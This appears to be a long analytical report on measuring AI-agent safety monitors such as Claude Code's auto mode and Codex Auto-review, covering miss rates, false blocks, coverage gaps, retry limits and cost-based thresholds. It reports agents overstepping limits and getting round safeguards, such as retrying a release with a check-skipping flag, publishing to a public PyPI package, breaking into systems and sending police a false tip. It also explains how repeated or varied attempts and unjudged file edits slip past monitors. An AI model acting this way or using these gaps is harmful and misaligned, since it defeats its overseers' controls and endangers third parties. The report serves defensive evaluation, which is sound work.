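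The fast check saves computation because only about one judged action in twelve needs step-by-step reasoning. The two prompts are also so similar that the system can reuse most of the work of reading the first. But the reasoning check can't correct the fast check's misses, so even a perfect reasoning check would leave the monitor with a miss rate of 6.6%. Most of the monitor's 17% miss rate, however, comes from the reasoning check.

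The miss rates for overeager actions are based on only 52 cases. The false-positive rate is based on a much larger sample of 10,000 tool calls, but Anthropic does not state whether these include the reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the rate among actions that the classifier checks is higher than 0.4%.

### What the agent does after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, along with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to get around the block. After a refusal to delete the shared branches, the agent might delete only the local copies, or list the shared ones and ask the developer which to remove. A false block therefore usually adds one more attempt. If every false block ended the session, one in ten of those harmless 25-action sessions would fail.

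Some false blocks do more harm than forcing the agent to retry. If the developer did want the shared branches deleted, an agent that removes only the local ones after the block has not done what was asked, and the developer may not notice. The published false-positive rate gives such a block the same weight as one that the agent gets past in seconds.

Many overeager actions begin when an agent meets an obstacle and tries another way. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, from the company's incident log, a safety check stopped a software release and the agent repeated the command with a flag that skips the check. An agent may treat a monitor's refusal as another obstacle, so the refusal's wording has to discourage such workarounds.

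*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording of the message sent after a block matters. Four small open models proposed operations such as releasing a data set or granting someone access. Before the operation ran, the data changed in a way that made the operation unsafe, and a guard blocked it. The researchers varied the message the model received and recorded how often it tried the same unsafe operation again.

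| Message after the block | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The data's version number changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version number changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A required condition no longer holds, with the current data | 5.2% |
| The specific condition that failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

After the vaguest message, Llama-3.2-3B retried 96.5% of the time, but Phi-4-mini retried only 21.8% of the time. Larger models may need less help. Still, saying clearly that the action was no longer allowed made far more difference than giving the exact condition. This is mildly reassuring about auto mode, which in most sessions now gives only the name of the broken rule as its reason, such as "Data Exfiltration".

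Auto mode also pauses after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million tries if errors were independent, and 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions. In practice, a pause nearly always happens because the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or the classifier keeps misjudging something ordinary. Anthropic considers the second cause more common and attributes it to missing information about the user's infrastructure.

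The limit on retries matters because each retry is another chance for the monitor to miss. If the monitor has a recall of 83% and its errors are independent, an agent that makes three different attempts at a dangerous goal will get at least one past it 43% of the time. The true figure is likely to be lower, because a classifier that has just blocked one version of a command will probably block a similar one. It would be closest to 43% for an agent that changes its approach each time.

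### When no person is present

Developers also run Claude Code unattended, for example as a step in an automated build, where nobody can answer a prompt. At launch, Claude Code ended the process when refusals reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working.

The change helps the agent finish the job. Three false blocks in a row could waste hours of work overnight under the old rule, whereas now the agent can skip the blocked step and do everything else. But Anthropic had described the limit as the backstop against an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user would not want, and unattended runs no longer have that limit. On the same assumptions as before, an agent that made ten different attempts would get at least one past the monitor 84% of the time.

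In unattended runs, Claude Code uses auto mode only if someone selects it. By default, it blocks every action that would need a person's approval, except those the developer has allowed in advance. This is safer than auto mode, but it blocks many harmless actions, and the developer has to predict what the agent will need.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies more on its sandbox. The agent acts freely inside the sandbox but has to ask before doing anything outside it, such as using the network or writing to other folders. Auto-review sends that request to a second AI model instead of the user. At launch in April 2026, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning.

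The reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it gets a condensed record of the session that includes the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself, but rarely does. With this information, it could find out where a job number came from. However, it is also exposed to the agent's arguments and to any instructions planted in the tool results, and OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

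In the earlier example of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer judged 720 actions and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. The user therefore faced 3 interruptions instead of 720. OpenAI reports that, across its internal use, the agent recovers without help from more than half of refusals.

The sandbox is a large part of why the reviewer refuses so few actions. The reviewer refused about 1% of the requests it judged. At the same rate, a monitor that judged all 10,000 actions would have refused 100. OpenAI therefore advises customers whose reviewer handles too many routine requests to widen the sandbox slightly, for example by adding a folder the agent often needs, before they loosen the reviewer's policy. The sandbox also reduces coverage, because the reviewer never judges what the agent does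 inside it.

OpenAI's published rates come from several kinds of data:

| Measure | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to leave the sandbox that the reviewer approved | 99.1% | Real use at OpenAI |
| All actions that went ahead, including those inside the sandbox | 99.93% | Real use at OpenAI |
| Overeager actions refused | 90.3% | Synthetic cases |
| Actions caused by prompt injection refused | 99.3% | Synthetic cases |
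| Sessions in MonitoringBench's hard set with at least one refusal | 96.1% | Test set |

The reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests that users had approved, which is OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a false-positive rate. This figure would overstate the reviewer's errors if some of the refused requests were dangerous, since people often approve dangerous requests.

None of the recall figures was measured on dangerous actions from ordinary use, because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few. Synthetic cases may be easier to catch. Anthropic's classifier caught 94.3% of synthetic data theft but only 83% of real overeager actions, though these are different kinds of danger. The 90.3% for Auto-review is therefore not evidence that it is better than auto mode. The 99.3% covers only attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers added attacks that delete or alter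 data, recall fell to 90.2%. They say the added attacks that the reviewer allowed were mostly ones it rated as not serious enough to block, and researchers often agreed with those ratings.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against Codex with Auto-review, and in none of 720 attempts against Claude models with auto mode. Little of that gap is due to the monitors, because with safeguards off the success rate was already 19.03% for Codex and 0.09% for the Claude models. Auto-review prevented roughly seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review soon after the test.

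Codex ends the agent's current turn after 3 refusals in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews. Because old refusals drop out of the count, occasional false blocks never add up to a stop, as they eventually would under auto mode's limit of 20 per session. A user who thinks a refusal was wrong can approve one retry of that exact action. The retry also goes through the reviewer, which receives the user's approval as context and can refuse again.

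### When false blocks become too frequent

About 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a refusal. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But false positives alone could produce the same figure if auto mode judges about 25 actions per session. Whatever the cause, Gusto's engineers seem able to tolerate the refusals.

A false-positive rate that is much higher, or concentrated on an essential action, is harder to tolerate. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released a version of Codex with new instructions for its reviewer. Vaughan, in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, reports that the reviewer then treated ordinary git pushes to private repositories (uploads of finished code to a shared server) as data theft. It also reportedly flagged software package publishing and routine password changes. Four days later, OpenAI restored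 the old instructions. In the release note that Vaughan quotes, the company blamed a "prompting regression" but did not say what the reviewer had blocked. Vaughan gives no false-positive rate.

If the report is right, it shows a case where an agent can't easily recover from a wrongly blocked action. An agent blocked from reading a log one way can usually find another, but it can't deliver code to a shared server without uploading it. Suppose a monitor judged 25 harmless actions in each session, one of them a push, and blocked only the push. Its false-positive rate would be only 4%, yet every session would fail at the last step. This kind of failure is hard to see in an average over all actions, so a developer should also check the rate for each common type of action. Testing the monitor's new instructions on a stored sample of harmless actions before release would probably have revealed the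 problem.

Fixed rules can produce far more false blocks than either product. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting something, paying money or sending data out. They applied the rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test in which agents handle tasks such as banking and travel booking, and some runs contain attacks. The rules fired in 70.1% of the successful attacks and in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

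The rules did badly because the recordings contain no approvals, so every payment broke the payment rule, whether the user or an attacker had asked for it. In the banking tasks, the rules fired in 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, which is little better than a rule that fires in every run. In the travel tasks, where risky types of action are rarer, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%. The researchers replayed finished runs and blocked nothing, so 29.3% is the share of harmless runs that the rules would have interrupted, not the share that would have failed.

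Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules are unfit for blocking and better suited to picking out runs for people to review. Even that would be hard if attacks were rare. If attacks succeeded in 2% of runs, fewer than 5% of the alerts would be real.

Rules that use more of the session's history, such as a check on where the agent got a payment's recipient, worked better. However, an attacker can forge that history. One planted line made a simple version of this check miss 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. A stricter version, which accepted a recipient only if it came from the lookup that was supposed to supply it, prevented this without causing extra false alarms.

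A rule can be both strict and precise if it checks the conditions that make an action safe. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, an agent might decide to release a data set after reading that it has passed validation. Before the release, someone adds a note to the audit log, which raises the data set's version number but leaves it just as safe. A guard that compared version numbers blocked 80% of operations after such harmless changes. A cruder guard, which reacted to any change anywhere in the system, blocked all of them. A third guard, which checked only the safety conditions, such as whether the data set was still valid, blocked none.

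All three guards stopped every unsafe operation that the researchers had planned for. When the researchers added five hazards that the precise guard's conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, it missed all five. A precise rule can be relied on only for the hazards its conditions cover. An AI classifier can recognize a danger that nobody listed, which is a good reason to accept its less predictable errors.

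### Changes since October 2026

Many people now get auto mode without choosing it. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several paid plans. It is also now the default in Claude Code's terminal and VS Code versions on every plan, with a few exceptions. The published rates of 0.4% and 17% are for the original classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier now uses Sonnet 5 by default, and since 16 October users can choose another model for checks that run outside Anthropic's servers. Anthropic did not publish a new false-positive rate when it compared a later version with human testers.

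Anthropic's servers now check actions in many sessions, and Claude Code refuses any action for which the server returns no verdict. On 6 November, the company also removed an automatic fallback for some users who turn off data collection (Anthropic, 2026). If the server can't check an action, Claude Code now asks the user or refuses, unless the user has switched back to the built-in classifier. An outage can therefore cause a series of false blocks without any error by the classifier, and the classifier's published error rates would not include them.

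OpenAI's changes look smaller. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, lists a November change that lets the reviewer reuse its history from earlier reviews. The entry gives no error rates.

Since 15 October, Claude Code's logs have distinguished the classifier's decisions from those made by fixed rules, and they can also include the built-in rule behind each block. Companies can use these logs to calculate how often the classifier blocks their agents and see which rules are responsible. To estimate precision, someone still has to read a sample of the blocked actions and decide which were dangerous.

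## What a missed detection costs and how misses are counted

A miss rate counts every dangerous action that a monitor lets through as one miss, whether the action destroys a temporary file or a company's customer records. The severity of a miss depends on how much damage the action does, whether anyone can undo it and how long it takes someone to notice.

### Three misses and their costs

If an agent deletes a temporary file that a program can recreate, the developer loses a minute rerunning the program.

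Deleting a table of orders from a company's live production database does far more damage. People notice within minutes because the company's website stops working. Engineers can restore the table from a backup, but the company loses any orders placed after it.

The harm from a leaked credential (a password, key or token that gives access to a system) depends heavily on how long the credential stays valid. If an agent posts the password for a cloud service on a public web page, nothing breaks, so weeks may pass before anyone notices. Changing the password takes a minute and stops further access, but it can't take back data that strangers have already copied.

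Leaks can also spread. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security exercises. The exercises should have had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a real security company's database.

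Anthropic had a model grade the harm in flagged Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Anthropic's examples are overwriting a scratch file for 0, deleting rows from a production database for 7, and leaking a company's entire source code for 10. The scale combines severity with reversibility but leaves out the time until someone notices. The scores also aren't proportional to harm, since leaking all the source code is surely more than 10/7 times as bad as deleting some rows.

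### Why the average cost misleads

Suppose the hypothetical company's monitor misses 1,000 dangerous actions, which takes about 19 months at 1.7 misses a day. Of these, 989 cost $10 each, 10 cost $10,000 each and one costs $1 million. The average is about $1,110, although no single miss costs close to that, and the worst miss accounts for 90% of the total.

A company that investigated 100 of the misses at random would have a 90% chance of leaving out the worst one. Its estimates would then average about $110, a tenth of the true figure. Even a careful study of past misses can badly underestimate the cost if the most expensive kind hasn't happened yet.

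Recall gives every dangerous action equal weight, however much damage it would do. Suppose that of 100 dangerous actions, 95 would cost a company $100 each and 5 would cost it $100,000 each. A monitor that misses 17 of the cheap ones has a recall of 83%, and its misses cost $1,700. A monitor that misses only the 5 expensive ones has a recall of 95%, but its misses cost $500,000. Developers should measure recall separately for each level of severity, though this leaves even fewer test cases for the most serious level.

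In its September assessment, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, caught two but missed the PyPI incident, which involved the misbehavior that worried Anthropic most.

### Why misses are hard to find

False alarms are easy to collect because developers often complain when a monitor wrongly blocks their commands, and anyone can read the alerts and count the wrong ones. On the hypothetical day of 100,000 actions, there are 408 alerts to read, but the 1.7 misses are among the 99,592 actions that the monitor let through. A reviewer sampling those actions at random would have to read about 59,000 to find one miss, which would take nearly five years of full-time work at 10 minutes per action.

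Some misses become known because they cause damage, but counting these gives only a minimum for the total, as with Facebook's count of observed missed bugs. A company can also have an AI model search old records for misses, but the model misses some too.

Anthropic found the first three of its incidents by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Anthropic discovered these in August, while assembling material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. It had gone unnoticed since January, about seven months.

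The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding the known incidents again is a sensible but weak test of the search. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four known ones. The known incidents may also resemble one another more than they resemble any undiscovered ones, because the same outside partner built all four exercises. METR has since agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred.

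### Where test cases come from

To measure recall, an evaluator needs actions already known to be dangerous. Anthropic has published miss rates for auto mode on several kinds of test case. The rates come from different versions of the classifier, but the choice of cases probably explains much of the variation among them.

| Test cases | Miss rate | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 17% | Includes only actions that someone noticed |
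| Synthetic data theft | 5.7% | Includes only methods that the test's designers thought of |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 7% | More malicious than what Claude does unprompted |
| Commands shown to human testers | 11% | Chosen to be clearly dangerous |

Real incidents are the most relevant cases, but they enter a test set only if someone recognizes them. Anthropic collected its real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits actions that looked harmless to the employee and did damage that nobody traced to the agent. Such actions are probably harder for a monitor to recognize too, so the true miss rate may be higher than 17%. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast check, so that check's measured miss rate of 6.6% is probably somewhat too low.

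Employee reports have the same bias, and they also overrepresent damage that people can see. Employees will notice a deleted branch the next time they need it, but they may never learn about a leaked token. Recall calculated from these reports therefore reflects how well a monitor catches deletions more than how well it catches leaks. Records that a company's safety systems have already flagged, such as the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic graded for harm, can't be used to measure recall at all, because they exclude whatever those systems missed.

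Synthetic cases let researchers test monitors without waiting for real incidents. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors for coding agents on generated cases because companies can't release their logs, real incidents are too rare for statistics, and real incidents lack a matching harmless run for comparison. The researchers cataloged 127 patterns of real incidents and had AI models write pairs of runs, one in which the agent does the task faithfully and one in which it goes wrong at a known step. They acknowledge that the generated runs look cleaner than real logs, which may make a monitor's job easier.

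Synthetic attacks can also be harder to detect than real ones. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate from Apollo Research is not the rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. Synthetic sets are most useful for comparing two versions of a monitor. On a set that Anthropic never had access to, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. An overall miss rate does not show these new misses, so a developer should also check which individual cases have changed.

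An agent that was trying to avoid detection would make any recall figure measured on ordinary mistakes too optimistic.

### What 52 cases can establish

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means about 9 misses. A different 52 cases might easily have produced 6 or 13 by chance. A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. It is roughly the range of true miss rates that would make the observed result unsurprising.

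Nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with any true miss rate from roughly 9% to 30%. If the true rate were 9.4%, a monitor would miss 4.9 of 52 cases on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of 2.1. If the true rate were 29.7%, the average would be 15.4 and the standard deviation 3.3. Nine misses are almost two standard deviations from either average, which is about the limit of what chance plausibly explains.

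For the hypothetical company with 10 dangerous actions a day, that range means between about 340 and 1,080 misses a year. Narrowing the range to 5 percentage points on either side would take about 220 cases. Collecting them is slow, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice and label it.

The 1,000 synthetic cases of data theft give a much narrower interval, from 4.4% to 7.3%. But the interval covers only chance variation, so it would be just as narrow even if the cases were nothing like real thefts. Anthropic also studied three incidents in depth and found that auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of them. These incidents were real and serious, but two out of three is compatible with a recall anywhere from 9% to 99%.

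### Actions that the monitor never judges

Gaps in coverage also cause misses, however good a monitor's recall is on the actions it judges. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, measured both coverage gaps and recall.

The AmPermBench benchmark consists of 128 requests for routine software maintenance: cleaning up branches, canceling jobs, restarting services and deleting artifacts (files that builds and experiments leave behind). The user's goal is clear, but the requests are deliberately vague about which items the agent may touch or how risky the work is. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. An action counted as dangerous if it went beyond what the user had authorized.

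Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. Among the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary by an AI news outlet, gives the underlying counts, which are enough to reconstruct what happened:

| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged and blocked | 27 | 22 |
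| Judged and allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Never judged | 51 | 42 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

The classifier evaluated 91 of the 142 dangerous actions (64% coverage) and blocked 27 of those 91 (30% recall). Auto mode therefore stopped 19% of the dangerous actions overall.

The 93 actions auto mode never judged were edits to files inside the project folder. When the expected command for a task was unavailable, the agent often edited the file that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. This was most common in artifact cleanup, where auto mode missed 92.9% of dangerous actions. Auto mode skips such edits because a developer can review them later in version control, but if a live service reads the edited file, the change may take effect before anyone reviews it.

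Even if the classifier had judged every action, with the same recall it would have caught only about 42 of the 142 dangerous ones. With perfect recall and the same coverage, it would have caught 91.

The classifier blocked 30% of the dangerous actions it judged and 32% of the harmless ones, so on this test a block was no evidence that an action was dangerous. In Anthropic's published data, by contrast, a dangerous action was about 207 times as likely to be blocked as a harmless one.

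### Why the stress test differs from Anthropic's figures

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload and do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. Coverage explains only the rise from 70% to 81%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the vague requests.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code. They counted only the actions that reached each product's monitor, so their figures are comparable with the 70%, not the 81%. Claude Code's monitor missed 13 of 24 dangerous actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%).

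They then looked for the rule that each dangerous action had broken. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment artifacts for a range of tickets. According to the benchmark's answers, the agent may delete only the user's own artifacts, but the request doesn't mention this limit. The agent tries to delete another user's artifacts, and the monitor approves the action. Of the 143 dangerous actions across the three products, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

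A monitor cannot enforce a rule it was not given. It could block an action because the request was vague, as Anthropic's instructions to its classifier suggest it should. But the harmless actions in this test came from equally vague requests, so a stricter monitor would have blocked more of them too. Anthropic's 52 cases differ because someone had recognized each one as going too far.

To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and had the monitors judge the same actions again:

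| Monitor | Dangerous actions missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Harmless actions blocked, original request | Blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell sharply, which moving a threshold can't achieve. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they attempted no dangerous actions in 384 runs. Clearer requests may therefore prevent more harm of this kind than a better monitor would. Real users would gain less, though, because the researchers took each sentence from the benchmark's answers, so it was always complete and correct.

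The experiment also shows that a measured miss rate can vary widely between runs. Claude Code's monitor judged the same 24 dangerous actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Measuring only recall can also make a broken monitor look better. When the researchers replaced the monitor's model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 because the new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the monitor's second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

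Some misses were actions that the monitor recognized as poorly authorized but still approved. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's monitor rated 30 dangerous actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. For 15 of the 16, it described the action as reversible or limited in scale. The benchmark counts these approvals as misses because the actions were unauthorized, but a company concerned mainly with serious damage might accept them.

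Severity also mattered in Ji and colleagues' test, where auto mode missed smaller mistakes more often than larger ones. According to Machine Heart, it missed 94.4% of dangerous actions when the request concerned the narrowest range of items, and still missed 77.6% when the request concerned the widest.

The stress test indicates well what happens when users give vague instructions about shared systems, but it poorly represents auto mode's average miss rate, because more than half of its actions were dangerous and the researchers wrote the requests to be ambiguous. Which study's figure is closer to the miss rate a company would see depends on how often real users write such requests, and neither study measures that.

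### When an alert comes too late

Ordinary recall counts a dangerous run as detected even if the monitor flags it after the damage is done. *StepShield* adds a measure of timing, the early intervention rate, which is the share of detected dangerous runs in which the monitor's first flag comes at the first dangerous step or up to three steps later. A flag before the first dangerous step does not count as early, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet.

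Felicia and colleagues tested four monitors on 108 dangerous runs and 108 matching harmless ones. Two of them show why timing matters:

| | AI model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 847 fixed text patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs detected at any point | 95.4% | 86.1% |
| Early intervention rate | 89% | 23% |
| Dangerous runs detected in time | 85% | 20% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 5.6% | 77.8% |

The third row is the product of the first two. If only a timely flag counts as a detection, the miss rate rises from 5% to 15% for the AI model and from 14% to 80% for the fixed patterns. The patterns did no better than flagging a random step. On average they fired five steps before anything dangerous happened, because they matched ordinary code. A blocking monitor that ended the run at the first flag would still have prevented the danger in many of those runs, but it would also have ended more than three-quarters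 of the harmless runs.

A three-step window is convenient, but it doesn't suit every kind of damage. If an agent collects passwords and sends them out two steps later, a flag in between prevents the leak, but a flag one step after an agent deletes a production table is too late to prevent the loss. The share of the AI model's detections that were early was highest for destructive actions, at 100%, and lowest for agents giving themselves extra access rights, at 72%. These figures are rough because there were about 18 dangerous runs of each kind.

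The paper also estimates that 60% of the AI model's alerts would be correct. This assumes that 8.1% of runs are dangerous, as in its larger test set, a rate the researchers call realistic. If one run in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 runs would include 10 dangerous ones, of which the monitor would detect 9.5. It would also flag 5.6% of the 9,990 harmless runs, or about 559. Precision would then be 1.7%, although recall would still be 95%.

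For a reporting monitor, the value of a late alert depends on how much harm is still to come. Suppose a leaked password costs a company $1,000 for each day it stays valid, and without a monitor someone would discover the leak after 60 days. An alert after one day would prevent 98% of the cost. An alert one day after an agent deleted a production table would be worthless, because the company would already have noticed that its website was down. A company could therefore count a late alert as a partial miss, in proportion to the harm it failed to prevent.

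Recent cases show that delay can matter even when the direct damage is small. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models taking actions they should not have taken on real websites. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach protected data, and used link-shortening services to get past a tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal impact.

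Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and that on 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site with a form for tips about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

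The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. If the tip had looked more credible, detectives might have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A better monitor could shorten only the time to detection, because how soon the company then calls the police depends on its procedures. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

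## Setting a threshold from the costs

The best threshold for a monitor depends on what its errors cost. OpenAI published a formula for weighing them when it described its AI code reviewer, a model that comments on proposed changes to a program. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want the reviewer's comments to maximize

*P* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *P*) × *F*.

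Here *P* is the probability that a comment is correct, *S* the cost that a correct comment saves, *V* the cost of having a person check it, and *F* the damage from a false alarm. Even a correct comment isn't worth making if *S* is smaller than *V*, for example when it points out a typo in someone's private notes.

### The break-even probability

The same formula works for a monitor's alerts. An alert is worth raising if the expression is above zero, which means that *P*(*S* + *F*) is greater than *V* + *F*, or

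*P* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose a reviewer paid $60 an hour takes five minutes to check an alert, so *V* is $5, and catching a dangerous action saves $5,000. If a false alarm costs nothing beyond the check, the break-even probability is 5/5,000, or 0.1%. If each false alarm also causes $20 of damage, for example by delaying work, the break-even probability rises to 25/5,020, or about 0.5%. An alert that could prevent a large loss can therefore be worth raising even if it is almost certainly false.

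This applies a general rule from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which is that a classifier should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The rule can also be used to infer from someone's threshold how they weigh the two kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, if each check costs $5, a company that refuses to check more than 100 alerts to find one real danger values finding it at no more than about $500.

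A monitor's threshold should depend on the stakes. An agent with access to a production database needs a stricter monitor than one that works in a scratch folder. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues that a system is badly built if its operators can't adjust the threshold to account for such differences.

The formula is correct only if reviewers recognize the danger whenever they read a correct alert. If they recognize only a share *c* of the real dangers they see, a correct alert saves *cS* on average. When *c* is 10%, the break-even probability in the example rises from 0.1% to 1%.

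It also assumes that reviewers stay equally attentive however many alerts they get. Suppose they see eight real alerts a day, and one more false alert lowers their catch rate by 0.01 percentage points. The expected loss is 8 × 0.0001 × $5,000, or $4, which nearly doubles the $5 cost of checking the false alert.

### Three settings for one company

Suppose that each miss costs the hypothetical company, with its 10 dangerous actions among 100,000 a day, $5,000, and that its monitor has three settings. The middle setting is the one used so far, and the strict one roughly resembles Anthropic's fast check alone.

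| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 8% | 9.5 | 7,999 | 0.12% |
| Middle | 83% | 0.4% | 8.3 | 400 | 2.0% |
| Lenient | 60% | 0.05% | 6.0 | 50 | 10.7% |

Suppose first that people check every alert, at $5 each, and that recognizing a danger prevents the whole loss. Because more false alerts make people less attentive, assume catch rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. At the strict setting, checking 8,009 alerts costs $40,040. The reviewers recognize 10% of the 9.5 real dangers, or 0.95, and the other 9.05 cost $45,250. The same steps give the other two rows:

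| Setting | Cost of checking | Catch rate | Dangers stopped | Dangers missed | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | $40,040 | 10% | 0.95 | 9.05 | $45,250 | $85,290 |
| Middle | $2,040 | 50% | 4.15 | 5.85 | $29,250 | $31,290 |
| Lenient | $280 | 90% | 5.40 | 4.60 | $23,000 | $23,280 |

The lenient setting is cheapest, although it has the lowest recall. The strict setting costs more than having no monitor, which would let through 10 dangerous actions at a total cost of $50,000. Under the strict setting, reviewers would spend 667 hours a day to stop about one of those actions.

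These totals depend heavily on the catch rates, which are guesses:

| Catch rates (strict, middle, lenient) | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50%, 90% | $85,290 | $31,290 | $23,280 |
| 40%, 70%, 90% | $71,040 | $22,990 | $23,280 |
| 50% at every setting | $66,290 | $31,290 | $35,280 |
| 100% at every setting | $42,540 | $10,540 | $20,280 |
| 13.6% at every setting, as for Anthropic's testers | $83,580 | $46,400 | $46,200 |

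If reviewers are equally attentive at every setting, the middle setting has the lowest cost unless they catch less than about 15% of real dangers. If they catch 90% at the lenient setting, the middle setting has a lower cost than the lenient one when they catch more than 69% at the middle setting. The strict setting has the highest cost in every row. Even with perfect reviewers, its cost would be higher than that of the middle setting with reviewers who catch half of real dangers.

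By the break-even formula, the middle setting is best. Moving from lenient to middle adds 352 alerts, of which 2.3 are real (0.65%), well above the 0.1% needed. Moving from middle to strict adds 7,600 alerts, of which only 1.2 are real (0.016%). The strict setting's overall precision of 0.12% is still above break-even because it includes the more suspicious alerts that the middle setting already raises. The formula should therefore be applied only to the alerts that a change of threshold would add.

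With the original catch rates, the formula gives the wrong threshold. Reviewers were already getting six real alerts and catching 90% of them. The 352 extra alerts cut that rate to 50%, which loses 2.4 catches. Reviewers would catch only 1.15 of the 2.3 new real alerts, so the company would pay for more checking and stop fewer dangers.

If the monitor blocks actions automatically, nobody has to recognize the dangerous ones, so the catch rate no longer matters. This example assumes that a dangerous action stays blocked and that a false block makes the agent try again, at a cost of $0.10. The last column shows the result if each false block instead halts a job worth $50.

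| Setting | Dangers missed | Cost of misses | False blocks | Total at $0.10 each | Total at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
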